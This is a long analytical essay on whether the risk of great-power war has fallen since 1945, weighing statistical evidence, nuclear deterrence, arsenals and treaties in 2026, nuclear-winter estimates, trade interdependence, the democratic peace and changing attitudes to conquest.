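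A more general problem with searching for the best year is that even a purely random series has some year that separates a violent stretch from a quiet one better than any other. That year will look significant unless the researcher accounts for how many others they tried. Fagan and colleagues tested the available search methods on a thousand artificial series of 600 wars, each with a single real change in the middle. Most methods failed to detect exactly one change. The researchers then applied the best performers to the real data and found changes around 1910 and 1950, and others around the 1830s and 1994.

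Spagat and colleagues chose 1950 partly on historical grounds, arguing that the Korean War left the Cold War heavily armed but more restrained because it alerted American and Soviet leaders to the need to manage their rivalry. They draw partly on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in 1980 that the Korean War brought high defence budgets, large armies in Europe, anti-Communist commitments around the world and the idea of limited war. Jervis was not looking for a break in casualty statistics, so his account is partly independent of those statistics. But Spagat and colleagues themselves concluded that the rivalry became more restrained, and they did so knowing how the following decades had gone.

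If the changes around 1910 and 1950 are real, they suggest that the years between them were unusually violent and that the world then returned to something more normal. Large wars began about once a decade before 1914 and about once every 13 years after 1939, which fits this interpretation. It is less reassuring than a permanent move towards peace would be, because whatever happened around 1910 could happen again.

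### What 81 quiet years can show

There are few great-power wars to study, so it helps to ask how much the years without one since 1945 should change someone's estimate of the risk. The example below uses illustrative numbers and compares two risks chosen for convenience.

Suppose the annual risk of a great-power war either stayed at 2 percent, or about two wars a century, or fell to 0.5 percent after 1945. By 2026 the world had gone 81 years without such a war, not counting the Korean War. The probability of that is about 19 percent (0.98^81) at the higher risk and about 67 percent (0.995^81) at the lower one, so it is 3.4 times as likely if the risk fell. Someone who initially considered the two possibilities equally likely should now think it 77 percent likely that the risk fell.

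Over the next 75 years, the chance of a great-power war is 78 percent under the higher hazard and 31 percent under the lower one. Weighting each by its probability gives

0.77 × 31% + 0.23 × 78% ≈ 42%

Someone can be fairly confident that the world has become safer and still put the chance of a great-power war within 75 years at 42 percent. Nearly half of that figure comes from the possibility that the risk never fell.

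The table shows what happens with other inputs.

| Assumptions | Probability that the lower hazard is true | Chance of a great-power war in 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% or 0.5%, even odds | 77% | 42% |
| 2% or 0.5%, starting 80% sure of the 2% | 46% | 56% |
| 2% or 0.5%, starting 80% sure of the 0.5% | 93% | 35% |
| 1% or 0.5%, even odds | 60% | 40% |
| 2% or 0.1%, even odds | 83% | 20% |
| 2% or 0.5%, even odds, counting Korea as a great-power war | 46% | 57% |

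Changing the starting odds moves the final estimate by about 20 percentage points. Lowering the annual risk in the safer scenario from 0.5 to 0.1 percent cuts the estimate by more than half. The record since 1945 provides little evidence for choosing between these two risks, because the probability of 81 years without a great-power war is 67 percent at the higher risk and 92 percent at the lower. Anyone who believes the risk has fallen as low as 0.1 percent a year therefore needs a convincing explanation of why the great powers stopped fighting.

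The last row shows how much the result depends on whether Korea counts as a great-power war. If it does, the record since 1945 gives no support to the lower hazard, because one war in 81 years is slightly more likely under a 2 percent hazard than under 0.5 percent. If the lower hazard began only after the Korean armistice in 1953, the calculation gives 43 percent, almost the original answer. The choice of start date matters here as it did in the dispute about 1945 and 1950, though that dispute involved 95 wars and this one involves a single war.

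The illustration also explains why the debate has lasted so long. By the usual 5 percent standard, it would take 149 years without a great-power war, or until 2094, to reject a constant annual hazard of 2 percent. The calculation also assumes that the hazard is the same every year, but it probably rises and falls with relations between the great powers, so the average since 1945 may be a poor guide to a decade of intense rivalry.

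### Looking back on a past that people survived

All of these calculations treat the years without a great-power war as ordinary evidence. Some people object that survivors can learn little from having survived. If a great-power war had killed everyone in 1962, nobody would now be counting the years since 1945. People can only look back on a past that someone survived, so they would probably find a quiet record however dangerous the period had been.

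The size of this effect depends on how likely a great-power war would have been to kill everyone. Under the 2 percent hazard, there was an 81 percent chance of at least one such war since 1945. If such a war had a one in ten chance of killing everyone, 21 percent of the possible worlds that still contain people would have had 81 quiet years, compared with 19 percent of all possible worlds. Under the lower hazard, the share rises from 67 to 69 percent. Someone who began by thinking the two hazards equally likely would now be 76.5 percent sure of the lower one, compared with 77.4 percent if they ignored the effect. If the chance of killing everyone were one in two, they would be 71 percent sure. The quiet years would be no evidence for the lower hazard only if every great-power war meant extinction, and the Second World War left about 97 percent of humanity alive.

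Philosophers also disagree about whether to make this correction at all. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but his survival still needs an explanation, and he should suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. By the same reasoning, the fact that people are alive today is evidence for the lower hazard, and including it restores the 77.4 percent exactly. People who were alive in 1945 are clearly in the prisoner's position, since they could have predicted whether they would survive and waited to see. It is less clear that people born later are, because they could not have wondered about their survival beforehand.

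Some evidence is not affected by this problem. People would remember a war that left survivors, so the absence of any such war between the great powers since 1945 does not need to be discounted as evidence. People also remember crises that nearly led to war, and the number of those crises is a separate clue to how dangerous the period was.

The objection is strongest for a war that would kill everyone, because such a war could not appear in the historical record however high the risk had been. Anyone who accepts the correction must estimate that risk from other evidence, such as what the weapons could do and how close they have come to being used.

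## Whether nuclear weapons prevent a third world war

The best-known explanation for the long peace is that nuclear weapons made great-power war too dangerous to start. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in 1945 and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, so for most of the period since the Second World War a war between them could have destroyed both. The claim that this danger keeps the peace is called nuclear deterrence, and it rests on four premises:

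1. Each side has a second-strike capability, meaning that it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack.
2. The leaders on each side know this and expect the other side to retaliate.
3. They value survival above victory.
4. The weapons stay under their control, so nobody fires them by accident or without orders.

If all four are true, no leader will deliberately start a nuclear war. To rule out a conventional war between nuclear powers, leaders must also believe that such a war could easily turn nuclear.

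In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1981) argued that before 1945 leaders often went to war because they misjudged who would win, and accepted the gamble because their losses would be limited even if they were defeated. Britain and France expected an easy victory over Russia in 1854. In 1914 Germany and France both hoped to win, although each thought the two armies were evenly matched. Waltz thought a leader facing nuclear weapons needs only a rough estimate of how many cities the country might lose, rather than a prediction of who would win. Such a leader could safely fight only for small gains, which are not worth much risk. Waltz later claimed that the probability of a major war between nuclear-armed states approaches zero.

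### Surviving a first strike

Deterrence is weakest when one side might destroy the other's weapons in a surprise attack. If both sides could do this, each would have a reason to strike first in a crisis, for fear that the other was about to. Waltz accepted this but thought a small surviving force would be enough to deter. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* quotes his view that even a low probability of highly destructive retaliation is enough. China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. An attack that destroyed 95 percent of them would leave about 31, and few political aims are worth losing even a handful of cities.

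The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 supports Waltz here. The United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, and only a few dozen missiles on Soviet soil could reach American cities. President Kennedy still did not want to risk an attack that some of those missiles might survive.

Missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target, make land-based nuclear forces harder to protect. One such missile can threaten up to ten silos, so leaders may feel pressure to launch their own missiles before they lose them (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*). Russia and the United States keep missiles on high alert for this reason, and China is developing a similar posture. Submarines reduce the pressure because they are hard to find, although advances in artificial intelligence might change that. But Pakistan's sea-based weapons are still in testing,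 and India may only recently have begun occasional patrols by a single nuclear-armed submarine.

### What leaders know and want

A leader may know that an enemy can retaliate and still doubt that it will. Retaliation would not restore the cities already lost, and a country that retaliated on behalf of an ally would invite an attack on itself. Waltz describes how doubts that America would take this risk led Britain to keep its own nuclear weapons and France to build some. He replies that people usually care more about defending their territory than an invader cares about taking it. This argument works well for an attack on a homeland but less well for Taiwan, where Beijing and Washington might each think the other cares less.

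Deterrence can also fail when leaders don't know what weapons the other side has. In 1962 Kennedy's advisers considered invading Cuba without knowing that Soviet forces there had nearly a hundred short-range nuclear weapons they could have used against a landing.

Not everyone puts survival first once it looks unlikely. On 26 October 1962 the Cuban leader Fidel Castro, who expected an invasion within days, urged the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to use nuclear weapons first if the Americans invaded. Khrushchev, who controlled the weapons, refused. But a leader with nuclear weapons who was about to lose a conventional war might reason as Castro did.

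The Cuban missile crisis ended on 28 October 1962, when Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba. Kennedy promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Kenneth Waltz cites the two leaders as examples of the caution that nuclear weapons produce. They were cautious by the end, but Khrushchev had sent the missiles when both countries already had nuclear weapons. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen recalled that the president had put the chance of war between one in three and even.

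### Accidents and false alarms

Both leaders also had less control than deterrence requires. On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow. The same day, American sailors dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some later accounts, the captain wanted to fire the torpedo and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Historians disagree about how close the captain came to firing.

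On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Relations were very bad, since Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles and reported a false alarm. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflected from clouds. One safeguard had depended on one man's judgement, but Petrov could not have launched anything himself. His superiors would still have had to believe the warning and decide to act on it, so the episode doesn't show that war was minutes away.

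The political scientist Scott Sagan thinks such failures are to be expected from the organisations that handle nuclear weapons. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a book-length debate, Kenneth Waltz argues that more nuclear-armed states would make the world safer, and Sagan argues that they would make it less stable. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate unfair because Waltz has to be right every time and Sagan only once.

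### Small wars between nuclear powers

Nuclear-armed states have fought each other several times. On 2 March 1969, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on the Ussuri river, and the two sides fought there again on 15 March. China had tested its first bomb in 1964 but could barely have reached Moscow with a nuclear weapon. In the summer of 1969, Soviet officials hinted at an attack on China's nuclear sites, and in September the two countries' prime ministers met in Beijing and agreed to hold talks.

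India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Within a year Pakistani soldiers had occupied mountain positions on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir, near the town of Kargil. India retook most of them between May and July 1999 and ordered its air force not to cross the line. The fighting killed enough soldiers to count as an interstate war in the Correlates of War dataset.

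In May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India went further and attacked targets inside Pakistan, including air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles. Kristensen and Korda call this the two countries' most significant armed conflict in decades. Although they report that both sides took deliberate steps to keep it conventional, they still consider rapid, unexpected escalation a serious concern.

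Political scientists call the problem behind these wars the stability–instability paradox. If both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, nuclear weapons do little to discourage a small conventional one. Pakistan could take the heights above Kargil because India was unlikely to risk its cities to get them back. Making small wars more likely to escalate would discourage them, but any that still broke out would be more dangerous.

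The overall risk of nuclear war depends on both how often rivals fight and how likely each war is to turn nuclear. As a made-up example, if two rivals fight a border war every ten years and each war has a 1 percent chance of turning nuclear, the risk of nuclear war is about 0.1 percent a year. If they fight only once every fifty years but each war has a 10 percent chance, the risk is about 0.2 percent a year, twice as high even though they fight less often.

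A small war could turn nuclear without anyone intending it, because many weapons can deliver either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Kristensen and Korda count five states with missiles of this kind (China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia). A country under attack from such a missile cannot tell which warhead it carries. Destroying these missiles on the ground may also eliminate part of the enemy's nuclear force, and the enemy may conclude that it has to use the rest quickly.

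Waltz would answer that the small wars stayed small, as his theory predicts. But there have been few such wars, and even if each had a one in ten chance of turning nuclear, the most likely result would be that none did.

### The arithmetic of rare failure

A small annual chance that deterrence will fail adds up over time, as it does for great-power war in general. If deterrence has a 1 percent chance of failing each year, it has about a 55 percent chance of failing at least once in 80 years. The table gives the 80-year chance for other annual rates, and the chance at each rate of getting through the 77 years from 1949 to 2026 without a nuclear war.

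| Annual hazard of nuclear war | Chance of at least one in 80 years | Chance of none in 77 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8% | 93% |
| 0.5% | 33% | 68% |
| 1% | 55% | 46% |
| 2% | 80% | 21% |
| 4% | 96% | 4% |

By the usual 5 percent standard, the record rules out only the hazard in the last row. The record is only twice as likely under a hazard of 0.1 percent as under one of 1 percent, though the two would justify very different attitudes to nuclear weapons.

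Some researchers have tried to do better by modelling how a war might start. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, a study of emergency foods, cites two models that put the probability of full-scale nuclear war at about 1 percent a year. Such models typically combine how often crises or false alarms happen with the chance that one of them leads to war. Historians can try to count the crises, but the chance that one leads to nuclear war has to come from judgement, because none has so far. If there had been ten serious scares since 1949, each could have had a 25 percent chance of causing a nuclear war, and it would still not be very surprising that none did.

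Kennedy's estimate for Cuba has the same problem. He put the chance of war at between one in three and one in two, which adds roughly half a percentage point to the average annual risk over 77 years. But he may have exaggerated the danger, since his recorded discussions show he was determined to avoid war, or underestimated it, since he didn't know about the short-range weapons in Cuba.

The failure of deterrence is not inevitable, because the annual risk can change. If the risk started at 1 percent a year and halved every 20 years, the chance that deterrence ever failed would be about 25 percent. Better warning systems and direct lines between leaders could lower the risk, while new rivalries could raise it again.

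### How large a nuclear war could be

If deterrence fails, the war could be much larger than any fought without nuclear weapons. The Hiroshima bomb killed roughly 100,000 people, by the lower estimates. At that rate, 650 weapons would kill 65 million people, the threshold for a planetary-scale war. The nuclear-armed states have about 4,000 warheads deployed on missiles and aircraft. This comparison is only a rough guide, because most modern warheads are far more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb, but commanders would aim many of them at silos and bases instead of cities.

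Famine might kill more people than the explosions. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, sets out how this could happen. Burning cities would send soot into the air. Rain and settling would remove soot from the lower atmosphere fairly quickly, but soot that reached the stratosphere, the layer above most weather, could stay for years, blocking sunlight, cooling the surface and reducing rainfall and harvests around the world.

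In 2022, Lili Xia of Rutgers University and her colleagues estimated how nuclear war would affect food supplies. The Conversation's *Even a limited nuclear war would starve millions of people*, by members of the team, describes six scenarios. The smallest is a war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-sized weapons, under 3 percent of the world's arsenal. In the largest, Russia and the United States detonate 90 percent of the world's nuclear weapons. Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* gives 5 to 47 million tonnes of soot for a war between India and Pakistan and 150 million for one between the United States and Russia. It puts cooling at 1 to 16 °C across the six scenarios.

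The team then estimated the calories available in each country after people had eaten the stored food. IPPNW's *Nuclear Famine 2022* (2022), a summary from an international physicians' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, reports that a war between India and Pakistan could kill tens of millions directly and more than 2 billion through starvation. Most lists of great powers exclude both countries, so a planetary-scale war might not involve a great power. The summary's estimate for a war between the United States and Russia is more than 5 billion deaths.

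These estimates depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, which researchers sharply dispute. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares the work of two groups that studied a regional war. Mills and colleagues, at universities and a civilian research centre, concluded in 2014 that it would cause a global nuclear winter, but Reisner and colleagues, at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, concluded in 2018 that it would not. The groups made different assumptions about the source of the soot and the kind of fire. Separate fires can merge into a firestorm if there is plenty to burn, and the rising column of hot air then carries soot very high. With less fuel, the fire may spread along a front, as many wildfires do, and send less soot to that height.

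Ross (2025) observes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that university scientists have generally predicted severe cooling and weapons-laboratory scientists have generally doubted it. He suspects that the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons has shaped their work. Scientists who want disarmament have an interest too, and neither motive is evidence of how much of a modern city would burn. The National Academies committee did not take a side and ran no models of its own. It identified fires and their emissions as among the most uncertain steps in estimating the climate effects, partly because modern buildings differ from those that burned in past city fires. Ross expects a United Nations study in 2027.

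The committee also thinks a country would be more likely to use about half of its arsenal than nearly all of it, which is a reason to doubt the largest scenario. Using half might not halve the cooling, however, because once the smoke is thick enough, more smoke blocks little extra sunlight.

The dispute over soot bears on whether nuclear deterrence saves lives on average. Suppose that without nuclear weapons, the chance of a great-power war would be 2 percent a year and such a war would kill 65 million people, for an average of 1.3 million deaths a year. Suppose also that nuclear weapons cut the chance to 0.5 percent. If wars between nuclear powers, including those that stayed conventional, killed a billion people on average, the expected toll would rise to 5 million a year. If they killed 200 million on average, it would fall to 1 million. Someone who accepts the famine estimates can therefore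 believe that deterrence usually works and still think the world would be safer without nuclear weapons.

In *Nuclear myths and political realities* (1990), Waltz denies that a breakdown of deterrence would mean Armageddon, and in earlier work he suggested that early use of a few very small warheads might frighten both sides into stopping. No war between nuclear-armed states has tested this. Leaders would have to negotiate while their communications were failing and each side wondered whether the next strike would hit its remaining missiles.

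### Arsenals and treaties in 2026

The number of nuclear weapons peaked at more than 70,000 in the 1980s. SIPRI estimates that nine states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, of which 9,745 were in military stockpiles available for use and 4,012 were deployed. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert. The total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads. Military stockpiles grew by about 130 warheads in 2025, and SIPRI expects the total to start rising in the coming years.

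China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. It has loaded missiles into three new silo fields and could have as many intercontinental missiles as Russia or the United States by about 2030. Its warhead stockpile is still much smaller than theirs, and even if it grew to 1,000, it would be about a quarter the size of the current American or Russian stockpile.

A third large arsenal weakens part of Waltz's case. He credited the long peace both to nuclear weapons and to there being only two great powers, each of which knew whom to watch. With three, at most one can have as many weapons as the other two combined, so if all three try to, the arms race has no natural end. Under Waltz's theory they do not need to try, because a country needs only enough weapons to inflict terrible damage after being attacked. Some American officials and commentators evidently disagree, since SIPRI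 reports that they cite China's build-up in arguing for a larger arsenal.

No treaty now limits the American and Russian arsenals. New START, signed in 2010, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and it expired on 5 February 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that President Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year. President Trump did not take up the offer and said he wanted a new treaty that included China. China refused, and Tandon's *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman as saying that its forces were on a totally different scale from those of the other two countries.

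The three presidents first discussed nuclear weapons as a group in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) gives these statements little weight, noting that the same countries made the same declaration in 2022 and have held talks on nuclear risks since 2010 without tangible results. Negotiations on arms limits had still not begun. The end of New START also ended the official data exchanges that had helped both governments and outside analysts judge US and Russian forces.

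More countries may want their own nuclear weapons. Waltz thought doubts about an ally's protection were one of the main reasons to build them, and such doubts have grown in Europe and East Asia. Germany and several other European states want closer nuclear arrangements with France or Britain, and France announced in March 2026 that it would enlarge its arsenal. In repeated polls, most South Koreans have favoured a national bomb. Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in 2018 that his country would build one if Iran did.

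Waltz welcomed a slow spread of nuclear weapons because he expected each new owner to become more cautious. But until a country building nuclear weapons has a force that could survive an attack, its enemies have a reason to strike. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, before Iran had built a weapon.

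## Whether trade, democracy and changed attitudes have made major war obsolete

Norway and Sweden have no nuclear weapons, yet neither expects the other to invade, and the same is true of Argentina and Brazil. Nuclear deterrence may explain why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought, but peace between countries like these needs another explanation, which might also apply to the great powers. The usual explanations are trade, democracy and changed attitudes to war.

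### Whether conquest pays

In *The Great Illusion*, the British writer Norman Angell (1909) made the best-known economic argument against war, that a modern country could not enrich itself by conquering another. Modern wealth depends on credit and contracts, so a conqueror who seizes property destroys much of its value. Because finance is international, the damage spreads to the conqueror's own banks and traders. A conqueror who leaves property alone avoids this damage but gains nothing, because the owners keep their wealth. Angell wrote that no individual German got any Alsatian property when Germany annexed Alsace in 1871. He also pointed out that investors paid 96 for Belgium's 3 percent bonds and only 82 for Germany's, although Belgium could not have defended itself against a great power.

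Angell argued that war was futile, not that it had become impossible, as many people remember. When war broke out in the Balkans in 1912, critics thought it had refuted him. Angell (1912) replied in *Peace Theories and the Balkan War* that the illusion he had described was the benefits of war, not its likelihood. He thought the likelihood depended on whether governments understood their interests.

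The argument therefore implies peace only if leaders go to war mainly for profit and know that conquest does not pay. The first assumption is weaker. Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia in 1914 because it saw Serbian nationalism as a threat to its empire, and it would have done so even if it had known that conquest would be unprofitable. Conquest can also pay for a while if the conqueror is ruthless enough. During the Second World War, Germany took at least a third of occupied France's national income in some years.

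### The failure of 1914

*Trading on Preconceptions* (Gartzke and Lupu, 2012) argues that the First World War is weaker evidence than it looks against the idea that trade keeps the peace, even though Germany, Britain and France traded heavily with one another before it. Among Russia and the main Western powers, the average country did about 10 percent of its trade with each of the others, compared with 5 percent among the eastern powers. Russia did 45 percent of its trade with Germany in 1913. Between 1871 and 1913, crises within the first group generally ended peacefully, while crises among the less connected eastern states often led to war. The war of 1914 also began in the east, between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, and spread through alliances.

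An obvious weakness of this comparison is that the eastern states were also fighting over the remains of the Ottoman Empire, which gave them more reason for war regardless of how much they traded. Gartzke and Lupu accept that they cannot prove that trade prevented the earlier wars. If they are right, trade might discourage the United States and China from attacking each other but still fail to keep them out of a war that began between other countries.

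It is also hard to tell whether trade causes peace or peace causes trade. Firms avoid countries that they expect their own government to fight. Gartzke and Lupu cite one statistical study that found more evidence of conflict reducing trade than of trade reducing conflict, and another that found no relationship after accounting for geography and for links between disputes. *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies* questions the assumption that war ends trade. An enemy needs a long time to turn the gains from some products into military strength, so a government can let its firms keep selling those products to the enemy. If trade can continue during a war, the fear of losing it is a weaker reason to avoid war.

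### Expecting to lose a trading partner

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that both sides of this debate focus too much on current trade, because leaders care more about how much they expect to trade later. A country that expects trade to continue has a reason to stay at peace, but one that depends on trade and expects to lose it may prefer war to waiting.

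Copeland gives an example of trade dependence in McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*, where he answers three reviewers of his book. Suppose a country's economy has a size of 100 without trade and 110 with it. Trade makes the country specialise, so if its partner later cuts it off, its economy falls to 85 rather than returning to 100. Its dependence is the full drop from 110 to 85, which is 25.

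The example can be extended to show when such a country would fight. Suppose it could go to war for secure supplies and expect to end up at 95 after paying for the war. If it had never traded, it would stay at peace, because 100 is better than 95. If it trades and thinks there is a probability *p* that the trade will last, peace is worth

110*p* + 85(1 − *p*) = 85 + 25*p*

This falls below 95 when *p* is less than 40 percent. A country that trades a lot but expects to be cut off can therefore have more reason to fight than one that never traded.

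Copeland's main case is Japan in 1941. The United States had cut off Japan's oil, and Japanese leaders expected their country to fall behind America and the Soviet Union, which both had plenty. They tried three rounds of diplomacy and moved decisively towards war only in late November, once it was clear that President Roosevelt would not relent. Benjamin Fordham, one of the reviewers, replies that who led Japan also mattered. Political violence, including assassinations, had helped produce a group of leaders so committed to Japan's status that they chose a war many of them expected to lose. Other leaders might have reacted differently to the same embargo.

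Copeland examined 40 periods of crisis or war between great powers from 1790 to 1991. He judged economic ties important in 30 of them, and his theory fits about 26 of those. By his count, Morelli and Sonno report in *On Economic Interdependence and War* (2017), the older view that trade simply discourages war fits only about three. But they object, as Fordham does, that he studied only periods that ended in conflict, so his list would omit any wars that trade prevented. Fordham gives the example of Britain and the United States, which traded heavily and stayed at peace after their 1895–96 dispute over Venezuela's border.

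Morelli and Sonno also compared pairs of countries, including pairs that stayed at peace. They found that pairs had fewer military disputes when trade with each other made up a larger share of their combined total trade, especially if they were close together. In the earlier study they build on, trade with the rest of the world has the opposite effect, apparently because a country with many other partners loses less by fighting one of them. These findings support the older view, but most of the disputes in such data are far smaller than a great-power war.

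### The trade war between the United States and China

The trade war of 2025 showed how quickly expectations can change. In April the United States and China raised tariffs on each other above 100 percent and tightened export controls, then spent the summer negotiating to scale these measures back. In October China extended its controls to the whole supply chain for rare earths, the metals used in motors, electronics and weapons. *It's Time for Avalanche Decoupling* (Freymann 2025) describes how President Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff, then began to back away when markets fell. Brookings' *Three potential pathways for US-China relations under Trump* reports that he and President Xi agreed to a one-year truce on 30 October. As part of the deal, the United States set aside a rule that would have extended its export controls to the subsidiaries of sanctioned firms. In May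 2026 the United States was still asking for a longer reprieve from the rare-earth controls.

The truce fits Angell's argument, since both governments stopped because continuing would have hurt them. But each also learned that the other was willing to cut off its supplies. In Foreign Press' *How the US-China Race Shifted from Tariffs to Chokepoints*, the China scholar Evan Medeiros says 2025 differed from earlier trade disputes because each side used goods the other could not easily replace to force it to back off. Asia Society's *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium on Trade* observes that knowing they can be cut off gives both countries a reason to depend less on each other, which gradually removes the mutual vulnerability behind the truce.

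In Copeland's terms, reducing dependence has two opposite effects. Suppose the country in the example finds other suppliers, so that losing its partner would leave it at 97 instead of 85. It no longer has a reason to fight for supplies, because even the worst outcome of peace is better than 95. But it also has less to lose from a war over something else, such as Taiwan. *Strategic Decoupling and Its Implications for US-China Relations* (Da, 2025) suggests that as the United States and China rely less on each other, they may have less incentive to negotiate, and uncertainty over Taiwan may grow. The worst period is probably before new suppliers are ready, when both countries still depend on each other but neither expects the trade to last. The United States was in that position with rare earths in 2026.

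If Copeland is right, the danger of war should rise when Beijing restricts exports and fall after a truce. Nuclear deterrence gives no reason to expect this, because the arsenals stay the same. So far the two countries have not fought, which fits both theories.

### Peace between democracies

Democracies have fought very few wars against one another, and by some definitions none. Political scientists call this the democratic peace, and Levy has described it as the nearest thing their field has to an empirical law. Most of the possible exceptions are borderline. For example, India and Pakistan both had elected governments when they fought at Kargil in 1999, but Pakistan's army planned the operation, and the country's prime minister later said the generals had kept it from him.

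Both wars and democracies used to be rare, so some sceptics think the absence of wars between democracies could be chance. This is more plausible the fewer pairs of democracies there were. If they made up 3 percent of the pairs of states that might have fought, and each of the 95 interstate wars since 1823 had broken out between a random pair, there would be a 6 percent chance that none was between democracies. If they made up 10 percent, the chance would be about 1 in 22,000. A more careful analysis by Kosuke Imai and James Lo in 2021 found that for some other factor to explain this pattern, it would have to be 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs.

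The evidence for the democratic peace is much weaker for great powers. Historians usually count three of the eight great powers in 1914 (Britain, France and the United States) as democracies, so only 3 of the 28 possible pairs were pairs of democracies. If each of the five twentieth-century great-power wars on Levy's longer count had been between two powers picked at random from the 1914 list, there would be a 57 percent chance that none was between democracies. The democratic peace may well hold for great powers, but the main reason to think so is that it holds for other countries.

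There are several explanations for the peace between democracies. Voters bear the burden of wars and can remove leaders who start them. Democratic politicians are used to settling disputes by compromise, and open debate makes it harder for them to bluff or prepare a surprise attack. During the Cold War most democracies were also allies of the United States against the Soviet Union, which would have kept them from fighting each other whatever their form of government. But they have stayed at peace with each other in the 35 years since the Soviet Union collapsed, so a common enemy cannot be the whole explanation.

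Trade is the other main rival explanation. In his reply to reviewers in McAllister and colleagues, Copeland says that democracy stops mattering in some statistical models once researchers include trade. He suspects that democracies are peaceful towards each other because they can convince one another that they will keep trading. Patrick Shea, another reviewer, doubts that anyone can separate the two, since democracy and trade encourage each other. Copeland answers that they do not always go together, since democracies put up high trade barriers against one another in the 1930s. But those democracies did not fight each other then, which seems to support the democracy explanation at least as much as the trade one.

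Whichever explanation is right, it offers little protection against the wars people worry about most, those between the United States, China and Russia, because no two of them are democracies. Democracies have often fought autocracies and have started some of those wars, including the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Voters' dislike of paying for wars should discourage wars against autocracies too, so either its effect is small or it works only when the other side is also a democracy.

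Unlike nuclear deterrence, the democratic peace also applies to countries without nuclear weapons and to the years before 1945, and the record in those cases supports it. But the number of pairs of democracies is probably shrinking. V-Dem, a Swedish research institute, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024, the first time in more than twenty years that autocracies were in the majority.

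### War as an outdated custom

In *Retreat from Doomsday*, the political scientist John Mueller (1989) argues that major war among developed countries has fallen out of favour, as duelling and slavery did. Gentlemen could have gone on settling quarrels with pistols, and slavery could still make money, but both customs died out because people came to find them repugnant. Before 1914 many educated Europeans called war noble and even healthy for a nation, while a small peace movement called it barbaric and futile. In his account, the First World War persuaded most people in the developed world that the movement was right, and by the 1980s the French and Germans no longer even considered going to war with each other.

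Mueller therefore thinks the Cold War would have turned out much the same without nuclear weapons. In *War and Ideas*, he also treats trade and economic ties as more often a result of peace than a cause of it.

This theory is difficult to test because the clearest sign that leaders have rejected war is that they do not fight, which is what the theory is meant to explain. The timing gives it some support. Mueller notes that in the 1930s Hitler kept assuring the German people that he hated war. He would hardly have done so if they had still thought war glorious, so attitudes had apparently changed before the atomic bomb. But Hitler started the war anyway, so a change in attitudes does not guarantee peace.

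E-International Relations' *Why is John Mueller Always Right?* describes how critics have also attacked the comparison with duelling. A duel needs two willing people, and a gentleman who refused lost only his reputation, whereas a country that gives up war can still be invaded. Governments also punished duellists, but no government stands above the great powers. Slavery is a closer parallel, but ending it took more than persuasion, including a civil war in the United States.

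Mueller allows for one exception. Major war could return if a leader like Hitler came to believe, perhaps correctly, that he could fight without setting off a massive war. Such leaders could matter even if they are rare. If three great powers each change leaders every ten years, and one new leader in a hundred is of this kind, the chance of getting at least one in a century is about 26 percent. Mueller accepts that nuclear weapons could be useful against such a person. His theory is therefore compatible with deterrence, since changed attitudes would make most leaders unwilling to start a major war and fear of retaliation might restrain the rest.

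In *War is on the Rocks*, Mueller (2021) extended his optimism to poorer countries and counted only four interstate wars in the previous thirty years. Less than eight months later, Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. His 1989 thesis covered only developed countries, so the invasion refutes it only if Russia and Ukraine both count as developed. If they don't, the thesis does not cover the part of Europe where a war between Russia and the United States would be most likely to begin.

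### The norm against conquest

Attitudes to seizing territory are easier to check than attitudes to war in general, because there is a record of which states disappeared. *The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal 2022) defines "state death" as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945 a state died every three years on average, nearly always by force, although there were only about a third as many states as there are now. At the same rate per country, the world today would lose about one state a year. Since 1945 outright conquest has become rare. North Vietnam took over South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990 but lost it within months. The United States overthrew the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq but did not annex either country.

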